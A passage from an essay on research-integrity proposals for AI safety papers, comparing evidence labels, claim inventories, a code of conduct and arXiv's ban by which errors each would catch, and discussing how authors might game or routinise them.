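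Critics also object that arXiv cannot enforce the rule, and they are partly right. Once somebody has found a leftover note, a moderator can confirm it in seconds, so arXiv can act against careless authors. It can do little about authors who delete such notes before submitting, because a moderator would normally need the code and logs to show that a clean-looking table is invented, and arXiv does not require them. Under a better rule, arXiv would respond to a leftover note by asking for the run behind every table in the paper, and would penalize authors who could not produce one.

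### What each proposal would catch

The proposals address different failures, and some failures escape nearly all of them.

| Problem | The six labels | Claim inventory (Vishwarupe and colleagues) | Code of conduct (Navaie) | arXiv's ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A projected number that looks measured | Yes, if the authors are honest | Yes, since there are no test materials to list | Yes, if someone asks for the replication package | Only if a leftover note gives it away |
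| A forgotten placeholder | No, because the authors think they measured it | If someone reads the released code | If a random check or a replication covers it | Only if a leftover note gives it away |
| A filter tested on its own patterns | If the authors recognize the problem | If a reviewer sees where the prompts came from | Probably, once outsiders attack the filter | No |
| A model trained on the judge that scores it | No, because the score could have been bad | If the inventory reveals the shared judge | If the verifiers use a different judge | No |

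The inventory would also miss many of these papers because it covers only highly capable models and tests of certain dangers. A small company's filter, for example, would usually be out of scope.

Labels and inventories take little effort, and they work best against mistakes that authors would correct if they noticed them. Finding a problem that the authors don't know about usually takes an outsider with access to the system or the code, and that costs money. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams that propose a credible way to refute a prominent claim. This would help with the last two rows of the table, where honest authors are most likely to mislead themselves.

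### Gaming, acceptance and routine

Authors can give their evidence a stronger label than it deserves. They can also claim that the evidence is too dangerous to share, or avoid calling a conclusion a safety claim. But a false label is easier to challenge than a vague sentence, because when an author writes "measured", reviewers can ask for the measurement log.

Navaie proposes that conferences and funders check a random sample of papers, and that outsiders try to reproduce major claims chosen by lottery. If a conference checked one paper in ten, a team with five mislabeled papers would have a 41% chance of having at least one of them checked. Navaie concedes that a wealthy organization could still produce convincing but empty paperwork.

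Honest labels may also make a paper less likely to be accepted. If two teams make the same guess about Spanish requests, and one reports "95.0%" while the other writes "projected, not tested", a hurried reviewer may prefer the first paper. Navaie describes this as a coordination problem, in which a laboratory that adopts the code alone takes on burdens that its competitors avoid. The obvious solution is for a conference to require labels from everyone, so that reviewers compare papers that follow the same rule.

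It isn't clear how much a label would hurt a paper's reception. Nine of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot discussed their residual risks and were still read. But a paragraph near the end of a paper is less conspicuous than a label in the abstract, and the pilot included no rejected papers for comparison.

Companies could also avoid a conference rule by publishing on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that laboratories submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that corporate reports lack. This is persuasive for university researchers, who need publications, but less so for the largest AI companies. They already announce their models and safety results in their own reports, and a conference rule would not cover most of those claims.

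The objection that labeling will become routine is the hardest to answer. If authors tick a box whether or not they have done the work, the tick has a likelihood ratio of 1 and readers learn nothing from it. This may already be happening with limitations sections, since papers in Navaie's two samples often acknowledged limits in prose but almost never tracked uncertainty in a structured form. A completed form can also contain obvious mistakes. In an invented example of a claim inventory, Vishwarupe and colleagues write that training "reduces" a refusal rate from 71% to 94%.

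People are less likely to fill in a short form by rote than a long one, which is a reason to start with six labels and reserve the eight-part code for claims that could justify a deployment. Someone also has to check whether the labels are true. Each year, a conference could pick 20 accepted papers at random and request the log behind one number labeled "measured" in each. If a tenth of such labels were false and checking the logs revealed them, 20 requests would turn up at least one false label 88% of the time.
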